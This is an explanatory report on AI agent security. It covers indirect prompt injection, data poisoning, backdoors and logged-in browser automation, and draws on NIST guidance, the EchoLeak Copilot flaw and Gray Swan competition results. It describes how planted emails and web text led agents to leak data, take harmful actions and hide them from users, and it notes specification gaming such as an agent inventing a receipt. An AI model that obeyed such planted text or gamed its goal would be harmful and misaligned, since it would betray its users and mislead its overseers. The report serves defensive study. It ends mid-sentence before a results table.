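# Indirect prompt injection, data poisoning and privileged browser automation as distinct risks of AI agents

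## What changes when a chatbot becomes an agent

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it use tools, in a loop, to pursue a goal. The tools may search the web, read a mailbox, run code, move money or operate a browser. A chatbot returns text to the person who asked a question, and that person decides what to do with it. With an agent, software acts on the model's output directly, often for many steps in a row. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that organisations can run such systems with little or no human oversight.

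Four security risks follow from this design. In indirect prompt injection, a third party places instructions in content that an agent reads while working for someone else. In data poisoning, an attacker plants false or hostile material in data the model learns from or returns to, such as its training data, a document collection or its own saved notes. An unsafe sequence of tool calls does damage even though each call looks permissible on its own. Privileged browser automation gives an agent a browser in which its user is already logged in to email, a bank or an employer's systems, so a misled agent acts with the user's rights on all of those sites.

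### The agent loop

A hypothetical assistant handles a worker's travel expenses. It reads the worker's email and hotel and airline web pages, keeps notes from one trip to the next, and can call a payments service. It can also use the worker's own browser, where the employer's expenses portal is already open. After a conference in Lisbon, the worker asks the assistant to file the hotel bill.

Before the model runs, the surrounding software assembles its context window, which is the text the model receives as input for its next output, including instructions, documents and tool results. At this point the window contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of each available tool, the notes from earlier trips and the worker's request.

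A chatbot would then output a reply, but the assistant's first output is a tool call, which is a request that the surrounding software run a function. In this case, the function searches the mailbox for messages from the hotel. The model cannot open the mailbox itself, so the software runs the search and copies the results into the same context window, below the instructions and the request. The model then runs again on the longer text.

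One of the emails contains the address of the hotel's billing page, and the second tool call opens that page. The third fills in a claim on the employer's portal. A fourth saves a note that this hotel sends its invoices by web link, and a fifth might instruct the payments service to pay an outstanding balance. After each call, the software adds the result to the model's context window. The loop ends when the model writes an ordinary message to the worker instead of a tool call, or when the software stops it, for instance because it has reached a step limit or needs the worker's approval. NIST's March 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning describes agents similarly, as systems in which software processes the model's output to perform part of a task, then returns the results to the model as additional context.

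Nothing inside the context window separates instructions from data. The developer's rules, the worker's request and the hotel's email reach the model as one run of text. Developers label the source of each part and train models to give some parts more weight than others, but no mechanism enforces this learned tendency. NIST traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to the missing separation. It compares the problem to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a website pastes a visitor's input into a database command and the database executes part of that input.

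Working in a loop exposes an agent to much more text that its user didn't write. A simple chatbot's user writes nearly all the text it reads, apart from the developer's instructions. Over five turns, the expenses assistant reads a web page and an unknown number of emails, none of which the worker wrote. A sentence that arrives on the first turn is still in its context window when it reaches the payment step.

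### Jailbreaks, direct prompt injection and harmful text

Attacks on chatbots usually came from their users. NIST calls these direct prompting attacks, and they require only the ability to type queries and read the answers, which every customer has. In a jailbreak, a user tries to make a model produce something its developer forbids, such as instructions for making a weapon. In direct prompt injection, the user types instructions meant to override the developer's. For example, a customer of an airline might try to make its help chatbot disregard the fare rules in its system prompt.

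Writers often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained that an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy misclassified jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. The 2025 edition puts both under the broader heading of direct prompting, but it also describes attackers who inject a jailbreak to override a system prompt, so the terminology is not fully settled.

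The difference between jailbreaks and prompt injections matters more once a model can act. A jailbreak gets around rules about content that the developer wants nobody to have. An injection passes off one person's instructions as another's, and those instructions may be ordinary. An expenses assistant, for example, is meant to pay invoices, so it could resist every jailbreak and still pay the wrong account.

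The immediate harm from attacks on chatbots was the text they produced. Some of it was dangerous, such as the weapon instructions, and some was confidential. NIST reports that, for certain combinations of model and dataset, a small set of fixed queries could recover more than 60% of the prompts that developers had written, and that researchers extracted fragments of copyrighted New York Times articles from language models. Chatbots also produced false text without any attacker, because language models produce wrong statements as fluently as right ones. Any of this text could do serious damage, but somebody generally had to read it and use it first.

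The distinction between chatbots and agents is not absolute. Chatbots that search the web already take in text written by strangers, and NIST's taxonomy covers demonstrations in which such text made them give false summaries or hide certain sources. Agents also remain exposed to direct attacks, since a malicious user can try to manipulate their tool calls and gain access to the systems behind them.

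### Strangers, authority, memory and action

Strangers can put text into an agent's context window. NIST classifies attackers by what they control. A jailbreaker has query access, while someone who can alter documents or web pages that a system will later read has resource control. An attacker targeting the expenses assistant can gain some resource control by emailing the worker. That attacker needs no account with the developer, so the identity checks and bans that developers use to discourage abusive users don't apply. NIST points out that the victim of such an attack is in many cases the system's primary user. A developer defending a chatbot against jailbreaks treats the user as the suspect, but here the developer needs to protect the user from an outsider.

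The assistant also has authority delegated by the worker and the employer. When it calls the payments service, it presents valid credentials, so the service has no obvious reason to refuse. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a June 2026 digest of comments that NIST received, highlights a remark by the consultancy BCG that the security question shifts from what a model can generate to what a system may execute. On that view, even a fluent and accurate model can be unsafe if its developer has given it too much access.

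Memory can carry an error from one job into later ones. A basic chatbot starts every conversation with an empty context window, apart from its standing instructions. The expenses assistant keeps notes, which its software loads at the start of the next job. If it records the wrong bank account for a hotel in March, the error is still there in June. By then the email that caused it is long gone from the window, and the note looks like something the assistant established itself. In its comment to NIST, the AI developer Anthropic listed persistent memory poisoning among the attack surfaces specific to agents, alongside prompt injection and the supply chain of tools.

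A reader can ignore a chatbot's false sentence, but a bank may be unable to recall a transfer made by an agent. NIST asked respondents how much progress has been made in practice on undoing agents' actions, including whole sequences of them. Docusign, the electronic-signature company, described a scenario in which a $1 million renewal goes through without a checkpoint.

In an agent, ordinary language steers the component that holds the authority. Older software has some of the same features. Spam filters read strangers' text, payroll software has authority to pay people, and databases store information. But payroll software follows fixed code, and barring a bug, no email can change its rules. This difference seems close to what the commenters had in mind. According to the Technology Policy Institute, they justified treating agents as a separate category by the combination of non-deterministic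 reasoning, delegated authority, persistent memory and autonomous action over many steps at machine speed.

### How NIST divided the risks

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published the request on 8 January 2026 and took comments until 9 March. It defined an agent system as one or more generative AI models plus "scaffolding software", which gives the models tools and some discretion over how to use them. Larger systems may contain several sub-agents and software that coordinates them. The request covered only systems whose actions can affect "external state", by which NIST meant persistent changes outside the agent system.

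Under that limit, NIST did not want comments on chatbots, or on systems that retrieve documents without acting autonomously, unless the comments bore directly on agent security. It also excluded weaknesses that agents share with other software, such as faulty login mechanisms, and the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks. The expenses assistant is within scope because it files claims and makes payments, whereas a chatbot that only explained the employer's travel policy would not be.

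NIST sorted what remained by the origin of the bad behaviour:

- Adversarial data can reach a model in use, as in indirect prompt injection, or corrupt it during training, as in data poisoning.
- Some models contain backdoors that somebody placed there intentionally. A backdoor is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.
- A model that nobody has compromised may still threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. One of NIST's examples is specification gaming, in which a system meets the letter of its goal and defeats the purpose. An expenses assistant with the goal of leaving no claim open might invent a missing receipt.

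The categories in NIST's request overlap. NIST's 2025 taxonomy lists backdoors among the possible results of data poisoning, so one corrupted model can count as both poisoned and backdoored. The request also groups indirect prompt injection with data poisoning, although sending an email and tampering with training data require quite different access. It has no category for browser automation, because a logged-in browser is a form of access that an agent can misuse whatever the cause of its misbehaviour. Similarly, an unsafe sequence of tool calls can result from either an injected instruction or an ordinary error. Another part of the request covers access, asking how developers could constrain the environments in which agents operate.

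In October 2026 NIST again distinguished manipulated from unmanipulated agents, in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The document contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. An action that results from prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor counts as instructed, because an adversary directed it. So if the expenses assistant follows instructions in a hostile email and pays a fraudulent bill, the payment is not in itself a control incident. Inventing a receipt with no one's prompting would be one if the consequences were serious enough. An investigator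 may not know which of the two has happened until someone finds the email, or has searched thoroughly enough to be fairly sure there was none.

The agencies had reason to write a new definition. According to the Technology Policy Institute, Anthropic and Microsoft had both told NIST that the incident definitions in existing federal law and guidance do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. The older definition, which NIST, NSA and CISA reprint, begins with events that jeopardise information or systems "without lawful authority". An assistant authorised to pay bills has that authority even when a payment causes harm. A later clause about violations of security policy would cover some of these cases, but only if the payment broke the employer's policy.

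### What respondents agreed on, and NIST's guidance since

In May 2026, NIST published AI 800-5, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). Commenters widely agreed that agents present novel security threats and that concern about these threats is a barrier to adoption. They also widely agreed that the fundamental principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting to deal satisfactorily with agents. They wanted the government to provide guidance on implementation, help with sharing information, and promote standards.

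The Technology Policy Institute counted more than 80 substantive comments. According to its digest, the most common position, which Amazon and Microsoft shared, was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks to agents rather than build a separate regime. Commenters ranked indirect prompt injection as the leading threat. Many recommended least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the access its task requires.

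This agreement is better evidence of what practitioners worry about than of how often harm occurs. Many of the commenters sell agents or products to secure them. Okta, an identity-management company, asked for agents to have "first-class digital identities," and trade associations asked for voluntary guidance. But Anthropic described new attack surfaces even though a company that sells agents has some motive to play down the danger.

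NIST's guidance since then is largely unfinished. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of "Artificial Intelligence", so an "SI agent" in a recent NIST document is an AI agent. The order also renamed the project that may matter most to organisations deploying agents, now called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. The project will adapt NIST's general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of AI, with one version for single agents and another for several agents working together. By its October update, it had offered a draft outline only for predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts.

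Work on agent identity has moved a little faster. A group of commenters had asked for each agent to have its own credentials, with narrow permissions that an administrator can revoke immediately. This would apply directly to the expenses assistant, which currently uses the worker's login. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) addressed the subject on 27 October, as the second part of a NIST series on the identity, authentication and authorisation of agents.

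*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), a draft successor to the 2025 taxonomy, came out on 9 November. It classifies attacks by the stage of a system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. According to NIST (2026), the draft focuses on attacks against agentic systems and has a new index for them. NIST is taking comments until 18 December.

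## Indirect prompt injection: instructions hidden in what an agent reads

In indirect prompt injection, a user gives an agent a task, and an outside author has written some of the material the agent reads for it. The attack succeeds when the agent follows instructions in that author's text, although the author has no right to direct the agent. The user is innocent and may never see the text.

*On Task, Off Track* (2026), which tests how well models resist such attacks, specifies that the developer's instructions should take precedence over the user's, and the user's over anything in third-party content. An agent may use facts from that content, and even guidance on how to do the task, but nothing in it can authorise a departure from what the user asked. For example, the expenses assistant can learn from a hotel's web page what a room cost, but nothing on the page can authorise it to email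 the hotel a copy of the worker's passport.

Attackers often hide their instructions, but an instruction in plain view can work too. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, sort injections along nine dimensions, including whether the user can see the instruction and whether the system treats its source as trusted. A company's assistant may trust all internal email, and a dishonest employee can exploit that by emailing it instructions. Chang and colleagues add that trusting a source doesn't authorise every instruction in it, because the user's task and the organisation's policies still set limits.

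### A formal statement

A formal definition needs to compare what the agent does with what it would otherwise have done. Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSys*, compare two runs of the same agent on the same task. In the clean run, every tool result is benign, and the agent leaves a trace τ, which records its actions and the results that came back. In the contaminated run, one tool result contains an outsider's instruction, and the trace is τ′. An indirect prompt injection occurs when

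Δ(τ, τ′) > 0

where Δ measures how far the traces diverge. The agent may call a tool that it would otherwise have left alone, such as the payments service. Or it may call the right tool with the wrong details, and pay the correct amount into the wrong account.

Taken literally, this condition is too easy to meet. Wen and colleagues let Δ count differences in tool results as well as in actions. The contaminated result already differs from the clean one, so an agent that ignored the instruction would still count as injected. Comparing only the actions solves that problem. But model outputs are also partly random, so two clean runs may still differ. *SoK* (2026), which maps the range of prompt injection attacks, defines the attacker's success as a probability over the model's possible responses. One could similarly measure how much the outsider's text raises the probability of a given action.

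A harder problem is that a stranger's instruction may be exactly what the user wants. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, give the example of a recipe. The oven temperature comes from an unknown website and changes what the agent does, but nobody would call it an attack. Their definition therefore has two conditions. For an action *a*, a user's objective *o* and a source *s* of the instructions behind the action, an injection has occurred when

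*s* ∉ *A* and *H*(*a*, *o*) = 0

where *A* is the set of sources that the system has authenticated, and *H* equals 1 if the action serves the user's objective and 0 if it does not. In their framework a message to the user is also an action, so a slanted summary can count as the result of an injection.

The two definitions work best together, because comparing the traces shows whether the outsider's text changed the agent's behaviour, and the two conditions help decide whether the change was legitimate. Software can't simply run either definition as a test. Siu and colleagues describe *H* as an ideal that real defences can only approximate, and the same is true of tracing which sentence in the context window led to an action. A single pair of runs can also miss a delayed attack. Chang and colleagues include instructions that apply only under a stated condition, and an agent that reads one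 might behave normally on one request and differently on the next.

### Why models follow text they should only read

A model receives its context window as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The markers that label the source of each part are also tokens in that sequence. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) attributes prompt injection to this design. Attention, the mechanism that relates parts of the input to one another, doesn't distinguish instructions from untrusted data.

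Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much the markers affect a model's internal activity. They wrapped passages of ordinary web text in the markers for five roles in turn: system, user, tool output, the model's private reasoning and its reply. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the role from that activity. Because the passages were identical across roles, the probe could only learn the effect of the markers.

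Ye and colleagues next ran the probe on a short conversation about gardening. With the correct markers in place, it gave the model's reasoning passages an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The average was 83% when they removed every marker, and 85% when they relabelled the whole conversation as user text. In that model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the style of a passage mattered more than its label. They found the same pattern in other models and for other roles, including text written like a user's request but labelled as tool output.

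This suggests that a model can represent an instruction on a web page much as it represents a request from the user. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where it measured the most. This is a correlation, but the probe measures confusion before the model produces any output, so the leak didn't cause the confusion.

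Ye and colleagues also distinguish two ways a model might resist an injection. It can identify the text as tool output and treat any instruction there as information, however the attacker words it. Or it may only have learned to refuse requests that resemble known attacks, in which case an unfamiliar one may get through. Ye and colleagues think current models rely mostly on recognising known attacks, because human testers still regularly defeat models that score almost perfectly on standard tests.

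The agent loop makes this worse, because the model processes a contaminated result again before every later action. Wen and colleagues tested undefended agents on tasks with four rounds of tool use. Attacks succeeded 61% of the time when the injected instruction appeared in the first round, compared with 6% when it appeared in the third. Repetition may not explain the whole gap, because an early instruction also leaves more of the task to interfere with.

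### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

NIST's comparison with SQL injection fits the cause of the problem, but it may mislead developers about the remedy. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made this argument on 8 December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In it, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, reports that many security professionals with web application experience misunderstand prompt injection because they assume it is like SQL injection.

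Parameterised queries reliably prevent SQL injection. A website's developer sends the database a command with blanks in it and supplies the visitor's input separately, so the database never interprets the input as a command. This is possible because a database distinguishes instructions, which it carries out, from data, which it stores or uses in a query.

A language model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. It predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, whoever wrote them. Developers can train it to favour certain text, mark outside content as data, or scan that content for attacks. David C thinks these methods all try to add a distinction that the technology doesn't inherently have, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

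David C would rather treat the model as a confused deputy, meaning a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority induces to use it on their behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy. A language model, David C argues, is "inherently confusable", so designers should assume that some attacks will succeed and limit the damage. Where an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model at all. (Siu and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for a user who gets an agent to open records that the user isn't allowed to see.)

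This argument is about models and doesn't settle what the software around them can enforce. David C recommends safeguards outside the model to constrain what the system can do. In Wen and colleagues' AgentSys, for instance, separate worker agents read outside content, and ordinary software passes only values in an agreed format back to the main agent. But the worker agents are still language models, so the content they read can mislead them into returning the wrong values.

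Companies that sell these systems don't promise a permanent fix either. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026), who works on the security of Google's generative AI, writes that indirect prompt injection isn't a technical problem one solves and moves on from. Google has little commercial reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

The history of SQL injection is discouraging. Security researchers described the attacks in the 1990s, but David C says the attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. It took a decade of data leaks to make the defaults safer. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build generative AI into most of their applications.

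### The first demonstrations

In 2022, researchers and hobbyists were overriding developers' instructions by typing their own. They generally assumed that the attacker was the person using the system. Greshake, Endres and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Not what you've signed up for* (February 2023) and coined the term "indirect prompt injection". At the time, companies were starting to connect chatbots to search engines, email and other software.

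The team demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools, and test applications they had built with GPT-4. Bing Chat could run in a sidebar of the Edge browser and read the page the user had open. The team found that instructions on the page could change Bing Chat's behaviour even when the user couldn't see them. They concluded that letting a model process untrusted text is similar to running a stranger's code.

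Greshake and colleagues then examined the harms an outsider might cause, including data theft, fraud, malware, biased summaries, loss of service and intrusion into connected systems. Some of their scenarios needed more capable agents than most people had at the time. For example, an email assistant might read an instruction in one message and send it on to other people, spreading the text like a computer worm. They anticipated instructions that persist in an assistant's memory, which is also a form of data poisoning.

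These qualitative demonstrations showed that the attacks were possible on particular systems in early 2023, but not how often an attempt would work. The paper's comparison with backdoors still holds, though. An indirect injection takes much less technical skill and control over the model than planting a backdoor does, because the attacker can write it in ordinary language and needs to know almost nothing about the model.

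### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that they could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak confidential information by sending its user an email. They named the flaw EchoLeak. Copilot is an assistant inside Outlook, Word, Teams and other Office programs that answers employees' questions using the emails and files each employee can open. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the researchers had spent about three months figuring out how Copilot works.

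*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack on Copilot by someone outside the victim's organisation who couldn't query Copilot and could only send email. The email had no malicious attachment and resembled normal business correspondence. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot would retrieve the email together with internal material and follow the attacker's instructions. It would put confidential details into its answer in a form that the employee's software, when displaying the answer, automatically transmitted to the attacker. The leak depended on that software because Copilot couldn't send email itself.

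*EchoLeak*, a short account from Aim Labs, a company research group, says that the attack could expose anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history, material fetched from the organisation's Microsoft 365 data, and the names of the user and the organisation. Microsoft had tried to prevent this kind of attack with a classifier to detect injected instructions, a filter for external links in Copilot's answers, and restrictions on which outside addresses the interface could contact, but the researchers got past all three.

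Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January. According to Goldman, Microsoft attempted a fix in April but found further problems in May. It completed the repair on its own servers that month, so customers didn't have to install anything. Both companies made the flaw public on 11 June. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, thought five months was very long for such a repair. He attributed part of the delay to the flaw's novelty, since it took time to reach the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them.

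Microsoft said that its customers were unaffected and that it knew of no attacker who had used the flaw. EchoLeak is therefore evidence only that such a theft was possible. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the entry in the Spanish national cybersecurity institute's catalogue, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft also assigned 9.3, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave 7.5. INCIBE lists the flaw as a command injection, the kind of comparison that David C warns against.

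EchoLeak was new mainly because the victim didn't have to click on anything. There had already been practical examples of such attacks, although Reddy and Gujral write that they were largely considered theoretical before EchoLeak. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw that a researcher discovered in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. An email could make Copilot collect sensitive information from the user's inbox, but the information leaked only if the user then clicked a link. Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, calls EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

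Similar flaws have turned up since. ShadowLeak affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. Stolen data would have left from OpenAI's servers, where an employer's monitoring might not detect it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025. In June 2026, The Next Web reported another Copilot flaw, SearchLeak, which took one click to exploit. Gruss had predicted that the problem would persist despite individual fixes, because agents handle trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process".

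### Hard cases

A filter that blocked every instruction in outside content would stop EchoLeak, but it would also stop an agent from following a recipe. What to block depends on how indirect prompt injection is defined, and some cases are borderline.

Sometimes the user wants the agent to follow instructions on a page. Chang and colleagues imagine a document with a line about where to send a finished report. That line is just part of the content if the user asks for a summary, but it is a legitimate command if the user asks the agent to carry out the document's instructions. In that case, the user has given some authority to the document's author, but only within that task.

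The limits of delegation are harder to state formally. Siu and colleagues consider a recipe page that tells a shopping agent to charge a specific one of the user's payment cards. They treat this as a violation because only the user should choose the card, even though buying the ingredients serves the user's objective. Yet under their formal definition, acting on an unauthenticated source is not a violation when the action serves the objective, so this case would not count as one. Their judgment of the example seems better than their definition. Someone who asks an agent to follow a recipe has delegated decisions about cooking, and a usable definition has to consider what the user delegated as well as whether the action is helpful.

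A site owner might add a note asking AI systems that summarise an article to mention a later correction. The owner is entitled to publish the note but has no authority over a reader's agent. Including the correction probably serves the reader, so the note wouldn't be an injection under Siu and colleagues' definition. A note asking for praise of the owner's products would be easier to condemn.

*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) studies a case between these two. In its experiments, a seller could write only about its own product and couldn't change the public facts about it. The product met the user's basic requirements, and the user made the final decision. The seller's instructions could still lead the agent to promote the product, using information about the user to persuade them. On average across six simulated users, the instructions raised the rate at which users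 chose the product by between 34 and 77 percentage points, depending on the test environment. Real people might respond differently.

Each of these recommendations could seem helpful, but Wang and colleagues count them as injections because the seller set the agent's goal. This classification fits the definition based on authority better than one based on usefulness. On this view, an agent should treat the site owner's note as information and include the correction only if the user's request calls for it. Someone who sees only the finished summary can't tell whether the agent did this.

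A page can also mislead an agent without giving it any instruction. If a hotel's website shows a false price and the assistant copies it into a claim, the assistant has followed the worker's request but used false information. This isn't an injection, although it may do just as much harm. A model that could separate instructions from data perfectly would still copy the price, and the remedy is to check it against another source. The distinction is less clear when a false statement implies an action. Telling an agent that a supplier has changed banks can have much the same effect as telling it to pay a new account.

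Definitions differ on whether an injection is direct or indirect when a user pastes a hostile document into a conversation. Greshake and colleagues describe a case in which someone pastes website text into a chatbot without noticing that it contains an added instruction. *SoK* classifies injections by their position, so this one would be direct because it arrives in the user's message. Classified by authorship, it would be indirect because an outsider wrote the instruction and the user is the victim. Authorship seems the better basis for a definition, but position still matters for defence, because the pasted text is labelled as user input and a system that trusts all user input will trust it too.

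People can write indirect prompt injections without malicious intent. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) mentions instructors who put unusual instructions in white text in their assignments to catch students who use language models. Instructors have authority over a student's coursework but not over the student's chatbot, so the hidden instructions are still an injection if the chatbot follows them.

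For the expenses assistant, the three parties are the worker, the assistant and whoever wrote the hotel's email. The worker asked the assistant to file the bill, so the dates and amount in the email should affect the claim. A false amount would be fraud but not injection. An instruction in the email to send the worker's other receipts to an outside address would be an attempted injection, and it would succeed if the assistant complied. Bank details are harder to classify. Invoices normally include them, so the worker has arguably let the hotel choose the account. But the worker hasn't agreed to let anyone who can imitate the hotel's email choose it, and a fraudulent account number doesn't have to look like an instruction.

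## How often injection is attempted and how often it succeeds

EchoLeak showed that an outsider could make a widely used assistant leak its user's data, but not how often such attacks are attempted or how likely they are to succeed. Contests and laboratory tests measure how often attacks on an agent succeed, while surveys of the web measure how much hostile text agents could encounter. Both measurements matter, because an agent that fails one test in a thousand but reads thousands of hostile emails may do more damage than one that fails one in three but is never attacked.

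The usual measure of vulnerability is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal under stated test conditions. The same model can score close to zero in one test and above 50% in another, so the conditions matter as much as the rate.

### A public competition

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses, ran a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes for hijacking AI agents. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, a rate of 3.2%.

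Each of the 41 scenarios began after a user had asked for something harmless and the agent had made a few tool calls. The participant could write text in one fixed place in the latest tool result, such as the body of an email, a code comment or an advert on a web page. The agent then had one turn, in which it could make several more tool calls. In eighteen scenarios the agent had tools for work such as shopping, healthcare and finance, in fifteen it wrote code, and in eight it operated a screen with a mouse and keyboard.

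In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email in the inbox gets the assistant to mark a message about a deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees an ordinary list of emails and misses the deadline.

To succeed, a participant generally had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer. Dziemian and colleagues reason that users tend to see only that answer, because the full log of tool calls is too long and complex to check. A program checked for the harmful action, and a language model graded the answer. An attack had to pass both checks in 32 scenarios, only the action check in seven, and only the answer check in two.

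Because of this rule, the overall rates understate how often the agents took the harmful action, concealed or not. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took it in about 16% of attempts and met the rule about the final answer in about 53% of those cases, which gives its overall rate of 8.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest overall rate in the competition, 0.5%, but it met the rule in only about 24% of the cases where it took the harmful action, so it must have taken that action in roughly 2% of attempts.

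The other models fell between these two. Two smaller Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, had rates of 1.0% and 1.3%, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 had 4.8%. Gemini gave way at least once in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds, and Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. (The results by model leave out four scenarios from a trial round.)

More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, but attacks succeeded nearly twice as often against Gemini. Across all the models, scores on that test correlated only weakly with attack success rates, and the correlation was not statistically significant. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability.

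Success rates also varied by type of work. Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on agents with ordinary tools, 3.1% on agents operating a screen and 2.5% on coding agents. The coding scenarios came from records of real programming sessions, so they may have been more similar to the models' safety training. Some results didn't follow this order, including Gemini's, whose rate rose to 16.2% when it operated a screen.

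Anthropic proposed the competition and advised on its design, and its models did best, which is a reason for some caution about the results. However, participants didn't know which model they were attacking, because the website gave each of them a different set of anonymous names for the models. Most models also drew a similar number of attackers.

The overall rate is biased in both directions. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, whereas someone emailing the expenses assistant would have to guess what else was in its context window. Gray Swan also asked developers to switch off the filters that normally screen a model's input and output. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are in a single turn.

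That seems right about the attackers' knowledge but not about their skill. The 3.2% average covers everyone who entered, including beginners, and a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, so an expert's success rate could be much higher. The denominator also includes every experiment that participants abandoned. They submitted only 67,634 attempts for judging, and 12.8% of those succeeded.

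### Attacks that carry over to other models

After the competition, Gray Swan reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks in this set that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5 but worked 25% to 64% of the time on other vulnerable models.

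Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks that beat a well-trained model exploit something basic about how language models follow instructions, while attacks on weaker models rely on simpler tricks. Participants could also see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, which may have made attacks look more transferable than they are. Still, a company gets little protection from keeping its choice of model secret.

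Some attacks also carried over from one scenario to another. One participant wrote a group of 63 nearly identical texts that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker with a text like that needs to know much less about a particular victim than the competition's rules assumed.

Newer models resisted this collection better. On Gemini 3 Pro, which wasn't in the competition, 16% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. But nobody wrote these attacks to target Gemini 3 Pro, and how well a model resists old attacks can be a poor guide to how well it will resist new ones.

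NIST had found a striking example of this in January 2025. Its researchers tested an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model, in a simulated workplace called AgentDojo. The strongest attack already known to researchers succeeded 11% of the time. Specialists then wrote new attacks for that agent, and the best of them succeeded 81% of the time. Nothing about the agent had changed between the two tests. (Attacks that adapt to a particular defence cause the same problem for tests of defences.)

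Gray Swan's previous contest, in spring 2025, was larger. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 agents, and more than 60,000 succeeded, a little over 3%. The success rates in the two contests are similar, but they can't be compared directly to measure progress, because the earlier contest mixed direct attacks with indirect ones, had no coding or screen-operating agents, and did not require participants to hide what the agent had done. In both contests, a model's general ability was only weakly related to its resistance to attack.

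### Scores that developers publish

Developers have replaced most of the models in the competition. Anthropic, for example, has moved from Opus 4.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). More recent evidence comes from system cards, in which developers describe how they tested a model before or after release.

In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, indirect attacks on the Sol version succeeded far more often than direct ones. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, an August 2026 update put Sol's failure rate at about 0.05% on direct attacks generated by GPT-Red, a model OpenAI had trained for that purpose. Indirect attacks succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, the other two versions.

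The indirect rate for Sol is about 75 times the direct one. The two rates come from different tests, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but a developer who looked only at direct attacks would badly misjudge an agent's safety. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes OpenAI's next model as more robust to prompt injection than Sol. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an external prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan.

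Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives more detail and compares models from several companies. Beam, released in November, is the company's first open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Reflection tested it on tasks from AgentDojo and a newer benchmark, AgentDyn. Each attack planted one message in a tool result, written as if from the user, with a request to do something else first, such as forward a security code to an outside address. Reflection then repeated the tests with a short policy in the developer's instructions that told the agent to treat tool results as data.

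The success rates for Beam and four other open-weight models were:

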